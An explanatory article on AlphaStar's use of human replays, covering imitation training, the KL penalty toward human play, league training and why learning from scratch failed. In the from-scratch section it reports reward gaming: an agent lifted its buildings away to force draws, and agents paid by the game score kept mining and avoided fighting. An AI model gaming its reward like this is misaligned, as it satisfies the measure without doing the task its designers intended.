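# Human replays in AlphaStar: imitation training, build-order conditioning and the KL penalty toward human play

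## The game, the agent and the training stages

AlphaStar is an AI system that the research laboratory DeepMind built to play StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment. In 2019 it became the first AI system to reach Grandmaster, the top league on the game's official server. DeepMind's researchers first trained a neural network to imitate people by predicting what human players had done in a large collection of recorded games. Copies of that network then played one another and learned from winning and losing, while a penalty discouraged them from drifting away from human play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the technical account, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) is a shorter version for general readers.

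### A match of StarCraft II

In the usual competitive form of the game, two players fight on one map. Each begins with a small base and a few workers, who gather minerals and gas. The player spends these on buildings, on soldiers and vehicles (all called units), and on research into better technology. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), whose paper *StarCraft II* opened the game to AI researchers, list four steps to victory: accumulate resources, construct production buildings, amass an army, and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings. Much of the strategy lies in the order of spending. Players call the sequence of constructions a build order. Resources spent on an early attack cannot go into more workers, so a failed attack leaves the attacker poorer for the rest of the match.

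Before the match, each player picks one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. The races have different units and buildings, and playing as or against each one calls for different strategies.

A player can see an opponent's units only when they are within sight of the player's own, so the player has to send a unit to find out what the opponent is building, then remember what it found. A plan that would beat one hidden army may lose badly to another. No single strategy beats all the others. As in rock-paper-scissors, strategy A can defeat B, and B can defeat C, while C defeats A.

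The game engine advances in steps of 45 milliseconds. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind study of learning from recorded games, puts the average match at 11 minutes, or roughly 15,000 steps. A player issues thousands of actions in that time. Each AlphaStar action specifies what to do (one of several hundred types, such as moving or building), which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking again. Together, these options give approximately 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step, compared with 18 in Atari games, a standard test for learning systems in the 2010s. The larger figure depends on how researchers connect the program to the game, and the point-and-click interface of 2017 allowed about 10<sup>8</sup> choices. In either case, no program could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

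AlphaStar receives a single reward for all of these choices when the match ends, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A poor purchase in the second minute may lead to a loss in the ninth, but the reward does not indicate which decision caused it.

### Policies and two ways of training them

The part of AlphaStar that selects actions is its *policy*, a function that gives the probability of each possible action, given what the agent has seen so far. In symbols it is

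$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z),$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the history of the match up to that point, including the agent's own earlier actions. The letter $z$ stands for an optional summary of the strategy in one human game. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the neural network, the adjustable numbers that training sets; AlphaStar has 139 million of them, of which it needs 55 million when it plays. The network does not weigh 10<sup>26</sup> complete actions side by side. It draws the parts of an action one after another, each draw depending on the ones before it, and the probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

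*Imitation learning*, or behaviour cloning, fits the policy's parameters to recorded human play. For each recorded situation, the policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the human's action more probable. The choice of recordings matters because this training doesn't reward winning, and a policy that copies a losing player perfectly scores as well as one that copies a champion.

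In *reinforcement learning*, the agent plays a match, and the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to a better outcome than forecast and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. The forecast comes from a value function, an additional output of the network that estimates how the match will end from the current position. Vinyals and colleagues also fed the opponent's observations into the value function, which makes the forecasts less noisy. This gives the agent no unfair advantage in real matches, because the value function is used only during training. Reinforcement learning *from scratch* starts with random parameters and uses no human data.

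In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, which get harder to beat as it improves. DeepMind's earlier programs for chess and Go learned this way. The known weakness is forgetting: an agent that has learned to beat its latest self may lose the ability to beat an older one. In a game with rock-paper-scissors strategies, the agent can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely. One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent faces a mixture of all its past versions. DeepMind found that even this did not produce strong StarCraft agents.

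### KL divergence

Keeping a learning policy near human play requires a measure of how far apart two policies are. AlphaStar uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same set of actions, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) defines it as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

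The KL divergence is the average over actions, weighted by $p$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Take an invented situation with two possible actions, expanding the base and attacking. Suppose a policy trained on human games expands with probability 0.8 and attacks with probability 0.2, and that after some reinforcement learning the new policy does each with probability 0.5. The divergence of the new policy from the human one is

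$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}\approx -0.235+0.458=0.223\text{ nats}.$$

If further training makes the policy attack 90% of the time, the KL divergence rises to about 1.15 nats. Moving from 20% to 50% attacks adds little to the penalty, while moving from 50% to 90% adds about four times as much.

Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence, so a KL penalty must specify their order. In the 50–50 case, averaging with the human policy's weights gives 0.193 nats instead of 0.223. If the human policy never attacks, a new policy that attacks half the time has an infinite divergence from it, because the formula divides by zero. The divergence in the opposite direction is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

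Imitation learning uses the same quantity as its loss. A recording contains one action per moment, so the "human distribution" there puts probability 1 on that action and 0 on every other. The sum then reduces to $-\ln q(a)$, where $q(a)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the human's action. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was 50% and 1.39 nats if it was 25%.

### Elo and MMR

Two rating scales describe how well AlphaStar plays. One is *Elo*, which originated in chess. Elo ratings are estimated from match results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only differences are meaningful, so the zero point is a convention. Researchers at DeepMind used Elo for games between programs, and in their experiments on AlphaStar's components they set zero at a bot that never acts. Their Elo points differ somewhat from those in chess,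 where a 400-point lead means an expected score of 91%. For the same lead, Vinyals and colleagues give a formula that yields 73% and a normal-curve approximation that yields 84%, so win rates calculated from their Elo gaps are only rough.

*MMR*, short for Match Making Rating, is Blizzard's rating of players on the official server. It works much like Elo and runs from roughly 0 to 7,000; a player above 3,500 is in the top 22%. Under Blizzard's model, a player who leads by $d$ points wins with probability of about $\Phi(d/568)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 100-point lead therefore gives a 57% chance of winning, and a 568-point lead gives 84%. MMR is not interchangeable with the Elo ratings used to compare versions of AlphaStar with one another, because it compares AlphaStar with people.

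### From replays to the league

The training ran in this order:

1. The researchers collected 971,000 *replays*, recordings from which a program can reconstruct every observation and action of a human game. All came from players above 3,500 MMR.
2. They trained one network for each race to predict the human actions in those replays.
3. They continued the imitation on a much smaller set of 16,000 games, using only winning play by people rated above 6,200 MMR. This is *fine-tuning*. The product of imitation alone, before any reinforcement learning, is the *supervised policy*.
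4. They started twelve agents from supervised parameters and improved them by reinforcement learning for 44 days, in a population that they named the *league*.

The league holds the twelve learning agents and frozen copies saved throughout training, almost 900 by the end. It extends fictitious self-play by giving agents different roles. DeepMind compares this to how a player improves with the help of friends, where a good training partner tries to expose a particular flaw and need not be able to beat anyone else.

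Three *main agents*, one for each race, learn to beat the whole league, and DeepMind eventually tested them against people. They play 35% of their matches against current main agents, 50% against frozen players from the whole league, and 15% against either past main agents that they can no longer beat or past main exploiters. When choosing among frozen players, the matchmaking favours those that often beat the agent. In its simplest form, the chance of meeting an opponent is proportional to that opponent's win rate against the agent. An agent that beats one rival in 90% of games and another in 50% therefore meets the stronger rival five times as often, and it never meets a rival that it always beats.

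Three *main exploiters* train only against the main agents, looking for weaknesses in them. Once an exploiter defeats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reaches a time limit, the league stores a frozen copy and the exploiter starts again. Six *league exploiters* train against the entire population, looking for strategies that no player in it can counter. The strategies an exploiter finds may be fragile. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, sets of three players in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found around 3,000,000 cycles involving at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone.

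Human data enter the reinforcement learning at four places.

| Where | How human data act |
|---|---|
| Initial parameters | Every agent in the league starts from the supervised policy. |
| Statistic $z$ | The policy can receive a summary of one human game's build order and units as an input, and main agents earn extra reward for following it. |
| KL penalty | The training loss grows as an agent's action probabilities depart from those of the supervised policy. |
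| Resets of exploiters | After the league stores a copy, a main exploiter always returns to the supervised parameters; a league exploiter does so with probability 25%. Main agents never reset. |

Only $z$ comes directly from the recordings at this stage. The starting point, the penalty and the resets all work through the supervised policy, so any habit that imitation failed to capture is missing from all three. The resets affect the main agents only indirectly. Each reset exploiter starts again from human-like play, and the main agents have to cope with whatever it develops.

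### The result

After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar's agents were rated 6,275 MMR for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues report that the agents were above 99.8% of ranked human players and at Grandmaster level with all three races.

In the last round of testing, the agents played 30 games per race on Blizzard's European server, where about 90,000 people held a rank. They won 25 games as Protoss and 18 each as Terran and Zerg. They played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part, and received no human strategy $z$ as input. Anonymity made the test a fair measure of ordinary strength, but it also gave opponents little chance to study the agent and plan against it. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings do not measure how well AlphaStar would perform against opponents who could play it repeatedly.

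AlphaStar also earned its ratings under limits that brought it closer to human conditions. It viewed the map through a movable camera, could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player, judged the conditions fair, though he was a member of the team and a co-author of the paper. A preliminary version, with looser limits on its actions and no such camera, set the better-known 10–0 record against Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz in December 2018.

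Other groups have since built StarCraft II agents. *Adaptive Command* (2025) highlights ROA-Star for impressive results in tests against professionals. Language models have been used to play the game more recently, against easier opponents. In *JEV-Star* (2026), an agent that used GPT-6 for planning won two games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, too few to estimate a win rate.

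## Why reinforcement learning from scratch failed

DeepMind's programs for Go and chess had become superhuman without learning from human games. An agent that learned StarCraft II only by playing would likewise have needed no replays, and it would have started with no human habits. Vinyals and colleagues tried this on a reduced version of the problem, but their agent finished below the easiest built-in opponent. They attribute the difficulty to exploration, in which an agent tries actions whose value it does not yet know.

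### The exploration argument

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that an agent already produces occasionally, and a network with random parameters starts by issuing more or less random commands. The reward at the end of the match gives little indication of which commands helped, a problem called *credit assignment*. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, notes that the delay in StarCraft can be long, since an early choice of units may matter only when the armies meet. AlphaStar observed the game every 370 milliseconds on average, so it made about 1,800 decisions in a match of average length.

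Many of those decisions achieve nothing unless others come before them. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of producing a Roach, a Zerg ground unit. A worker called a Drone must first build a Roach Warren. A larva can then turn into a Roach, using 75 minerals and 25 gas. People learn this from a tutorial or the text on the screen. An agent that starts from scratch has to discover each step by chance, without a reward for any of them, and the game contains thousands of such dependencies. The agent must also choose which Drone to use and where to place the building, among thousands of coordinates, although neither choice matters much.

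Exploration remains hard after an agent has learned to play a little. Vinyals and colleagues consider a policy that builds ground units and handles them well. If it tries aircraft, its results get worse because it has never practised handling them. To do better than before, it would have to build the right aircraft and control them skilfully over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen through random variation.

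Suppose, for example, that the agent wins half its matches with ground units, so the value function predicts an average reward of 0. In a few matches it happens to build aircraft, and it wins 30% of them. Its average reward in those matches is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is below the prediction, so the algorithm makes building aircraft less probable. A well-practised air strategy might win 70% of matches, for an average reward of +0.4. But the agent would have to lose many matches to get that practice, and each loss makes it less likely to try aircraft again. It therefore stays at a *local optimum*, a policy that every small change makes worse even though a much better policy exists.

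AlphaStar's training loss included an entropy term, the usual way to encourage exploration. This term favours policies that keep their choices somewhat random. The randomness acts on one action at a time and will occasionally produce an aircraft, but an air strategy requires following a plan for minutes.

The same problem may have appeared in another DeepMind experiment, with agents that did have human data. When the researchers removed the cap on how many actions an agent could take, its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,392 Elo. They had expected faster agents to be stronger. They tentatively suggest that the agents focused more on refining their control of units than on learning varied strategies.

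### The odds of finding an opening by chance

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a good opening consists of 20 choices and that an untrained agent gets each one right with probability 0.1. If the choices are independent, the agent plays the whole opening correctly with probability

$$0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}.$$

DeepMind limited each training run in this experiment to 10<sup>10</sup> steps, or 5 million matches at roughly 2,000 steps each. The expected number of correct openings in a run is 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, so the agent would need about 20 trillion runs to play the opening once.

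By the same formula, if imitating replays raises the chance of each correct choice to 0.8, the agent completes the whole opening with probability $0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$, or about once in 87 matches. Five million matches would then contain nearly 58,000 correct openings for reinforcement learning to build on.

The calculation overstates how hard it is to start from scratch. StarCraft II has many workable openings, and even a sloppy one may work against a weak opponent. If one opening in five million were good enough, the agent could expect to try one once within the budget.

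An agent can also learn before it finds the complete sequence. If it received feedback after every choice, it could learn each one separately in about ten attempts, for a total of about 200 instead of 10<sup>20</sup>. With a win-loss reward, it gets such feedback only to the extent that a partly correct opening wins more often than a worse one. Self-play helps because the opponent is as weak as the agent, so a small improvement can decide a match. The number of attempts actually needed is somewhere between 200 and 10<sup>20</sup>, and only experiments can determine it.

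### Results against the built-in bots

DeepMind and Blizzard published early experiments with reinforcement learning from scratch in 2017, together with the software interface that later projects used. Vinyals and colleagues trained three network designs as Terran against the easiest built-in bot, also playing Terran, on one map. They ran each design 100 times with different settings, for 600 million steps a run. No agent won a game. With the win-loss reward, the most successful agent learned to lift its Terran buildings off the ground and move them out of range. The bot struggled to destroy them within the 30-minute limit, after which the match counted as a draw. The agent then received a reward of 0 instead of −1, although it was no closer to winning.

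The researchers also tried using Blizzard's game score, which gives rewards throughout the match. The score adds up the player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings. It rises when workers mine and falls when the player loses units or buildings. Spending leaves it unchanged, because a new unit counts for as much as the minerals it cost. Most agents trained on the score kept their initial workers mining and built nothing, since this earned rewards without their having to learn to fight.

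Agents learning from scratch struggled with even a small part of the game. In an exercise called BuildMarines, the researchers removed most of the irrelevant actions and rewarded the agent for building marines, the basic Terran soldiers. The agent still had to produce workers, supply depots and barracks, in that order, before it could build marines. The best learning agent averaged 6 marines, while a DeepMind game tester, whom the researchers describe as a novice, averaged 138.

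The AlphaStar experiment of 2019 used a much stronger learning system and about 17 times as many steps. Vinyals and colleagues report these ratings:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| AlphaStar agent without human data | 149 |
| Built-in very easy bot | 418 |
| Built-in elite bot, the strongest that does not cheat | 603 |

An agent that used human data in all the ways AlphaStar does reached a rating of 1,540 in the same set-up. Under the paper's two rating formulas, the agent without human data would score roughly 25% to 34% against the very easy bot and only 59% to 65% against the bot that never acts.

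Reinforcement learning from scratch failed in a limited test, which covered one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and had no exploiters. Removing the human data also removed the pseudo-rewards for following a human build order. The researchers did not replace them with other intermediate rewards, so the agent learned from match outcomes alone. Each agent's training system processed about 50,000 steps per second, so the run's 10<sup>10</sup> steps would take a little over two days, while the league trained for 44. The agent learned far too slowly to compete within those steps, but the experiment doesn't show what it would have reached after 44 days or with a better method of exploration.

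*An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan that predates the experiment's publication, gives one possible reason why the beginning might be the slowest part. DeepMind needed almost three years of research to produce an agent that beat Wünsch, who was not playing his usual race, and seven more days of training to produce one that beat Komincz playing his own race. Irpan concluded that the gap between knowing nothing and playing reasonably well is much larger than the gap between playing reasonably well and playing like a professional. Early in training, the signal is so weak that the agent makes no progress. However, AlphaStar had already crossed the first gap by learning from replays, so the three years do not measure how long learning from scratch would take.

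### Go and Dota 2 without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), started with random parameters and the rules of Go. After three days and 4.9 million training games, it won 100 games to 0 against an earlier program that had learned first from human games and had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In StarCraft II, 10<sup>10</sup> steps allow about 5 million matches, so the number of games cannot explain why AlphaGo Zero succeeded and the StarCraft II agent did not.

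Go has far fewer possibilities to search than StarCraft. A player has at most 361 points to choose from, compared with 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions in AlphaStar's interface, and a game lasts a few hundred moves. Both players see the whole board, and a program can work out exactly what position each move leads to. AlphaGo Zero could therefore look ahead, running 1,600 simulations of possible continuations before each move. It then trained its network to predict the move that this search preferred, so the network had a target to learn from at every move as well as the result of the game. This makes credit assignment much easier. In StarCraft the opponent's army is hidden, and Vinyals and colleagues designed AlphaStar without search to avoid the errors of an imperfect model of the game.

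An agent also learns more from random play in Go than in StarCraft. A Go game between two random players ends with a winner, so even the earliest games give some information about which moves are better. But two StarCraft agents that never learn to attack can keep playing until time runs out.

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing Dota 2, is a closer comparison. Dota 2 is a team game with hidden information, long matches and real-time decisions. The agents learned from self-play without human games, defeated a team of professionals and won 99.4% of their matches against online players. OpenAI gave them *shaped rewards*, which are hand-designed rewards for intermediate achievements such as earning gold, killing opponents and destroying towers. Slightly better play could therefore increase an agent's reward within minutes, even in a match that its team went on to lose.

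OpenAI also had other help. Vinyals and colleagues note that it simplified some rules, restricted the choice of heroes and used hand-written programs for parts of the game. Its agents also did not have to view the game through a camera. Sun and colleagues point out that a Dota 2 team controls at most five units, while a StarCraft player controls tens or hundreds. The shaped reward addresses the exploration problem most directly, but comparing two games cannot show how much of the success was due to it. The BuildMarines exercise is a reason for caution, because its agents made little progress even with a reward aimed at the task.

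### StarCraft II with simplified actions

Research at Tencent provides a better test of the exploration argument, because it uses the same game with different actions. Sun and colleagues gave their learning agent, TStarBot1, no human games, and its reward, like AlphaStar's, was the result of the match. But it chose from 165 *macro-actions* instead of individual commands. These were routines written by the researchers, such as building a Roach Warren or sending the army from one zone of the map to attack another. Fixed rules picked a random Drone and a random valid site for each building, and in battle made each unit fire at the nearest enemy and retreat when its health was low. The program also contained the table of prerequisites and used it to block choices that were not yet possible.

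With these macro-actions, the agent learned from scratch in days. It won at least 75% of its games against the level-2 bot after about 30 million frames, and did the same against the level-10 bot, which cheats, after 3.5 billion. The reward was as sparse as in DeepMind's run, so a sparse reward alone does not prevent learning. The macro-actions had removed the need to learn long exact sequences, leaving a strategy short enough for the agent to learn.

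TStarBot1 relied on a large amount of human knowledge that the researchers had coded by hand. Its rules fixed how it controlled battles, so it could not learn a new way to do so. It also played only Zerg against Zerg, on one map. Informal estimates on a StarCraft forum put the level-10 bot between the middle and the top 30% of human players, well short of Grandmaster.

Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, relied less on human data. They turned the most frequent command sequences in experts' replays into macro-actions. Agents then learned through reinforcement learning to choose among these macro-actions, without imitating when the experts had used them. The best agent won 93 of 100 games against level 7, the strongest bot that does not cheat. It played only Protoss against Terran, on a small map, and built only two kinds of combat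 unit.

The researchers' comparison of rewards fits the exploration argument. Against easy bots, the win-loss reward worked about as well as their hand-designed rewards, but against level 7 it was clearly worse. Agents early in training rarely beat a strong bot, so nearly all their matches end with the same −1, and the algorithm has little to compare. The researchers got better results by starting the agent against weak bots and moving it up to stronger ones. Blizzard's score was again a poor reward, because agents could raise it while passing up a chance to attack the enemy's base.

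Reinforcement learning without human data has more recently succeeded in a simpler game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in which players move armies across a grid and try to capture a hidden enemy general. They deliberately left out human data, shaped rewards and leagues of past opponents. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also ranked first in all ten weekly standings of the public one-on-one ladder.

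This is strong evidence that a game doesn't require human data just because it is a real-time strategy game with hidden information. But Generals.io has no workers to manage and no technology tree. An agent can attack almost from the start, without first building a chain of prerequisites, so the game lacks the hardest part of the StarCraft problem. The language-model agents that played StarCraft II in 2026 don't settle whether StarCraft requires human data, because their models had been trained on human writing before they played the game.

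### The case that human data limit an agent

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that relying on human data does AI more harm than good in the long run. David Silver led the AlphaStar project with Oriol Vinyals, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They grant that a system can become competent at many things by imitating people, but argue that a system that only imitates can't discover what people have missed and inherits their errors. For example, an agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago would think about physics in Newton's terms. To move beyond Newtonian physics, it would have to make predictions and check them against the world.

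Silver and Sutton's second objection is that if a person scores the agent's actions before seeing the result, the agent cannot learn a strategy that the person underrates. They also observe that strong expectations from human data reduce the need to explore, which is the benefit AlphaStar's designers wanted. They see a "new ceiling" in this reliance on people. As evidence that programs can go beyond it, they cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess and Go, whose strategies changed how people play both games. Within a day of training, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat a similar network that had learned from human games, even though that network was better at predicting experts' moves.

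Starting from human data did not hold AlphaStar at the level it reached by imitation. Reinforcement learning, with a reward based on match results rather than human judgment, raised its average rating from 3,699 MMR after imitation to about 6,050. Silver and Sutton's own examples also combine human data with learning from experience. They list StarCraft II among the games in which reinforcement learning matched or exceeded people through self-play, citing AlphaStar, whose self-play began with imitation. Another of their examples, DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, started with around 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million of its own.

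It is harder to say whether human data limited AlphaStar's strength. Its final ratings are close to those of the best players whose games it had studied, which could be due to the human data, the training time, the cap on its actions or the learning method. A fair test would compare it with an agent of similar strength that had learned from scratch, but the paper's only agent trained from scratch was too weak to beat the very easy bot. On this evidence, human data were the practical way to get a strong StarCraft agent in 2019. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that relying on human data makes the method less general, since it works only where people have left many demonstrations.

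Human data would have been useful even if training from scratch had succeeded. AlphaStar had to play people, and Vinyals and colleagues wanted it to cope with the strategies that people are likely to use. An agent trained only against copies of itself may be strong against them but unprepared for an opening that is common on the public server.

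## Choosing replays and training a policy to imitate them

The plan to play against people influenced which games Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind chose to imitate. Above all, they wanted a diverse supervised policy, because it would guide the agent's exploration during reinforcement learning. Games between top players would have provided better examples, but there are far fewer of them. The researchers therefore trained the policy first on a large collection of games by players of mixed ability, and then on a small selection of games won by very strong players.

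### The replay dataset

Blizzard publishes anonymised replays from the StarCraft II ladder, its official matchmaking system. About 20 million games were available when Mathieu and colleagues assembled a similar dataset for their 2023 study. Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 replays from game versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6, all by players with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 3,500.

Using replays from a few neighbouring game versions keeps the rules nearly constant. Blizzard adjusts the game in updates called balance patches, and a build order that works before a patch may fail after it. The rating threshold removes beginners' games without limiting the data to experts.

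The researchers trained a separate network of the same design for each race. A later comparison by Mathieu and colleagues supports this choice. Their version of AlphaStar's supervised agent won 82% of its games against the "very hard" built-in bot when each race had its own network, and 75% when one network learned all three races. They describe this bot as the strongest that does not cheat, so it is probably the one that Vinyals and colleagues call the elite bot.

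### Turning a replay into training examples

A StarCraft II replay stores both players' commands and the match's random seed rather than video, so a program has to run the match again to recover what each player saw. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (Opanowicz, 2021) describes a small agent modelled on AlphaStar and trained on a single PC. Preparing about 18,000 replays took two days.

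The next step is to discard every moment at which the player did nothing. In the data of Mathieu and colleagues, this cuts a recording to a twelfth of its length and leaves about 1,250 observations per player in an average match. Each remaining example contains what the player could see, the action the player took, and the delay before the next action. The policy has to predict the delay as part of the action. In a live match, the agent acts, waits for the predicted delay, and then observes the game again.

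Without this step, about 11 in 12 examples would show a player doing nothing, so a policy that always predicted "no action" would usually be right but would never build anything. Vinyals and colleagues found that adding predicted delays to a basic network raised its win rate against the elite bot from 0% to 7%.

The delays also slow the agent's reactions, because it cannot respond to anything while it waits. A person who pauses for three seconds keeps watching the screen and would react to a sudden attack, but the replay records only the pause. An agent that copies the pause may notice an attack up to three seconds late.

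People and programs also give commands differently. A person selects some units, chooses an ability and clicks on a target, while AlphaStar's interface combines these steps into one action. People scroll across the map by holding the mouse at the edge of the screen, but Opanowicz's agent had to give exact coordinates for every camera position. He kept only the last position in each chain of camera movements, because the network would have had trouble imitating the intermediate ones.

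### The imitation loss

Mathieu and colleagues divide an action into seven parts, or *arguments*. Their policy predicts them in a fixed order: the type of action, the delay, whether to queue the command behind earlier ones, how many times to repeat it, which units should carry it out, which unit it targets, and which point on the map it targets. Each prediction depends on the earlier ones. For example, if the action is to build a Roach Warren, the policy should choose a Drone to carry it out.

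For each argument, the loss is $-\ln q(a^*)$, where $q(a^*)$ is the probability the policy gave to the recorded choice $a^*$. The KL divergence reduces to this form because the recording contains only one choice. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.11 nats.

The losses of the arguments add up to the loss of the whole action. Suppose that a player sends a Drone to build a Roach Warren, and that the policy gave probabilities of 0.5 to this type of action, 0.4 to the delay, 0.25 to the Drone and 0.1 to the building site. The whole action had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the loss is

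$$0.69+0.92+1.39+2.30=5.30\text{ nats}.$$

The choice of where to place a building contributes most to this loss, although another site might have been just as good. A low loss therefore means that the policy predicts human actions well, but not necessarily that it plays well.

Over a whole recording, the training algorithm minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t\sum_i \ln \pi_\theta\!\left(a_t^{i}\mid a_t^{1},\dots,a_t^{i-1},s_t,z\right)+\lambda\sum_j\theta_j^2,$$

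where $a_t^i$ is argument $i$ of the action at step $t$. The last term is L2 regularisation. It penalises large parameters, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual games, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Vinyals and colleagues minimised the loss with Adam, a standard algorithm that adapts the size of each adjustment to the parameter concerned. The network usually received the strategy summary $z$ as well.

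Players often do different things in the same situation, and the loss is lowest when a policy's probabilities match how often they do each. If 60% of players expand and 40% attack, a policy with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67 nats. A policy that expands 90% of the time has an average loss of 0.98 nats, because it gives attacking a probability of only 0.1. Imitation therefore preserves a variety of strategies, but also common mistakes. Mathieu and colleagues describe the resulting policy as a smoothed version of all the players in the dataset.

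DeepMind also gave the network the matchmaking rating (MMR) of the player it was imitating. When the agent played, they set this input to the highest value so that it would imitate the strongest players. The network could still learn the basics of the game from weaker players' replays.

How well an agent learns from replays also depends on the design of its network. Vinyals and colleagues started with the basic network with predicted delays, which won 7% of its games against the elite bot, and added three components in turn:

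| Component added | What it does | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer network | Selects units from a list whose length changes during the match | 36% |
| Transformer | Relates each unit to the other units | 71% |
| Scatter connections | Place information about units at their positions on the map | 87% |

### Fine-tuning on games won by strong players

Vinyals and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the 16,000 games won by players above 6,200 MMR raised the win rate against the elite bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss-versus-Protoss games. Replacing AlphaStar's camera view with a camera-free interface had the same effect on a supervised agent.

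The selection required both a high rating and a win. A win alone is weak evidence of good play, because the ladder pairs players of similar ability. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the winner of a match between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a match between two professionals.

Fine-tuning starts from the parameters from the main phase and uses the same loss. Mathieu and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times smaller and trained on a tenth as many observations. The aim is to shift the policy towards stronger play without losing what it learned from the larger collection. AlphaStar's fine-tuned agents could still build every unit in the game, and their play varied from game to game.

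Mathieu and colleagues later tested AlphaStar's race-specific supervised networks with and without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised their win rate against the very hard bot from 82% to 94%, so the benefit extended beyond Protoss against Protoss.

### Tests of these choices in 2023

Vinyals and colleagues did not publish experiments on how they filtered the replays. Mathieu and colleagues tested several of these choices in 2023, on a somewhat larger dataset. They used the same threshold of 3,500 MMR but included games up to version 4.9.2, which gave them 1.4 million games. Each game is recorded once from each player's side, giving 2.8 million recordings, with about 3.5 billion observations after idle moments are removed. A single network learned all three races on ten maps.

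The win rates below are against the very hard bot. The researchers trained only one network per setting because of the cost, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance. They consider the results reliable because the experiments led to consistent conclusions.

| Main training data | Recordings | Fine-tuning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games above 3,500 MMR | 2,776,466 | None | 84% |
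| All games above 6,000 MMR | 64,894 | None | 65% |
| Only wins above 6,000 MMR | 32,447 | None | 51% |
| All games above 3,500 MMR | 2,776,466 | 21,836 wins above 6,200 MMR | 89% |

Imitating only the best players produced a weaker agent than imitating players of much more varied skill. Mathieu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of games. Their training runs normally used about 10 billion observations, or about three passes through the full dataset. A run of that length on 65,000 recordings of average length would repeat every example more than 100 times. The network can then lower its loss by memorising particular games, which doesn't help in new ones.

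The same strong games were useful once the network had learned from the full dataset, which supports training in that order, as AlphaStar did. The researchers also tried to get winning play without filtering the replays. They trained the network with the result of each match as an input, then set that input to a win when it played. The agent seemed to ignore this input and played no better.

#### Amount of data

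An agent trained on 10% of the recordings won almost as often as the best agent, but much smaller datasets hurt performance considerably. Ten per cent is still about 280,000 recordings, more than four times as many as the set above 6,000 MMR, so this is consistent with the filtering results. The result suggests that AlphaStar's 971,000 replays were more than enough for a network of this kind to learn ordinary play. However, the experiment measured only wins against one bot, and a smaller dataset might lack uncommon strategies that matter for diversity.

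#### Batch size

A training algorithm doesn't adjust the network after every example. It averages the loss over a batch and then makes one adjustment. With the total number of observations fixed at 10 billion, larger batches gave better agents:

| Observations per batch | Adjustments in the whole run | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.2 million | 70% |
| 16,384 | 610,000 | 79% |
| 32,768 | 305,000 | 84% |

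The agent improved even though the network was updated only a quarter as many times. A likely reason is that players' choices vary a lot, and averaging over more of them makes it clearer which update would help. The result was 79% both with a batch of 16,384 separate moments and with a batch of 256 sequences of 64 moments.

Opanowicz saw a similar improvement with far fewer resources. His agent first trained on batches of 32 and won between 22 and 27 of 100 games against the easy bot, depending on the bot's race. After further training on batches of 512, it won between 61 and 66. The larger batches may not account for all of the improvement, because he also trained the agent for longer and picked the best of several saved versions for the second test.

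#### Memory

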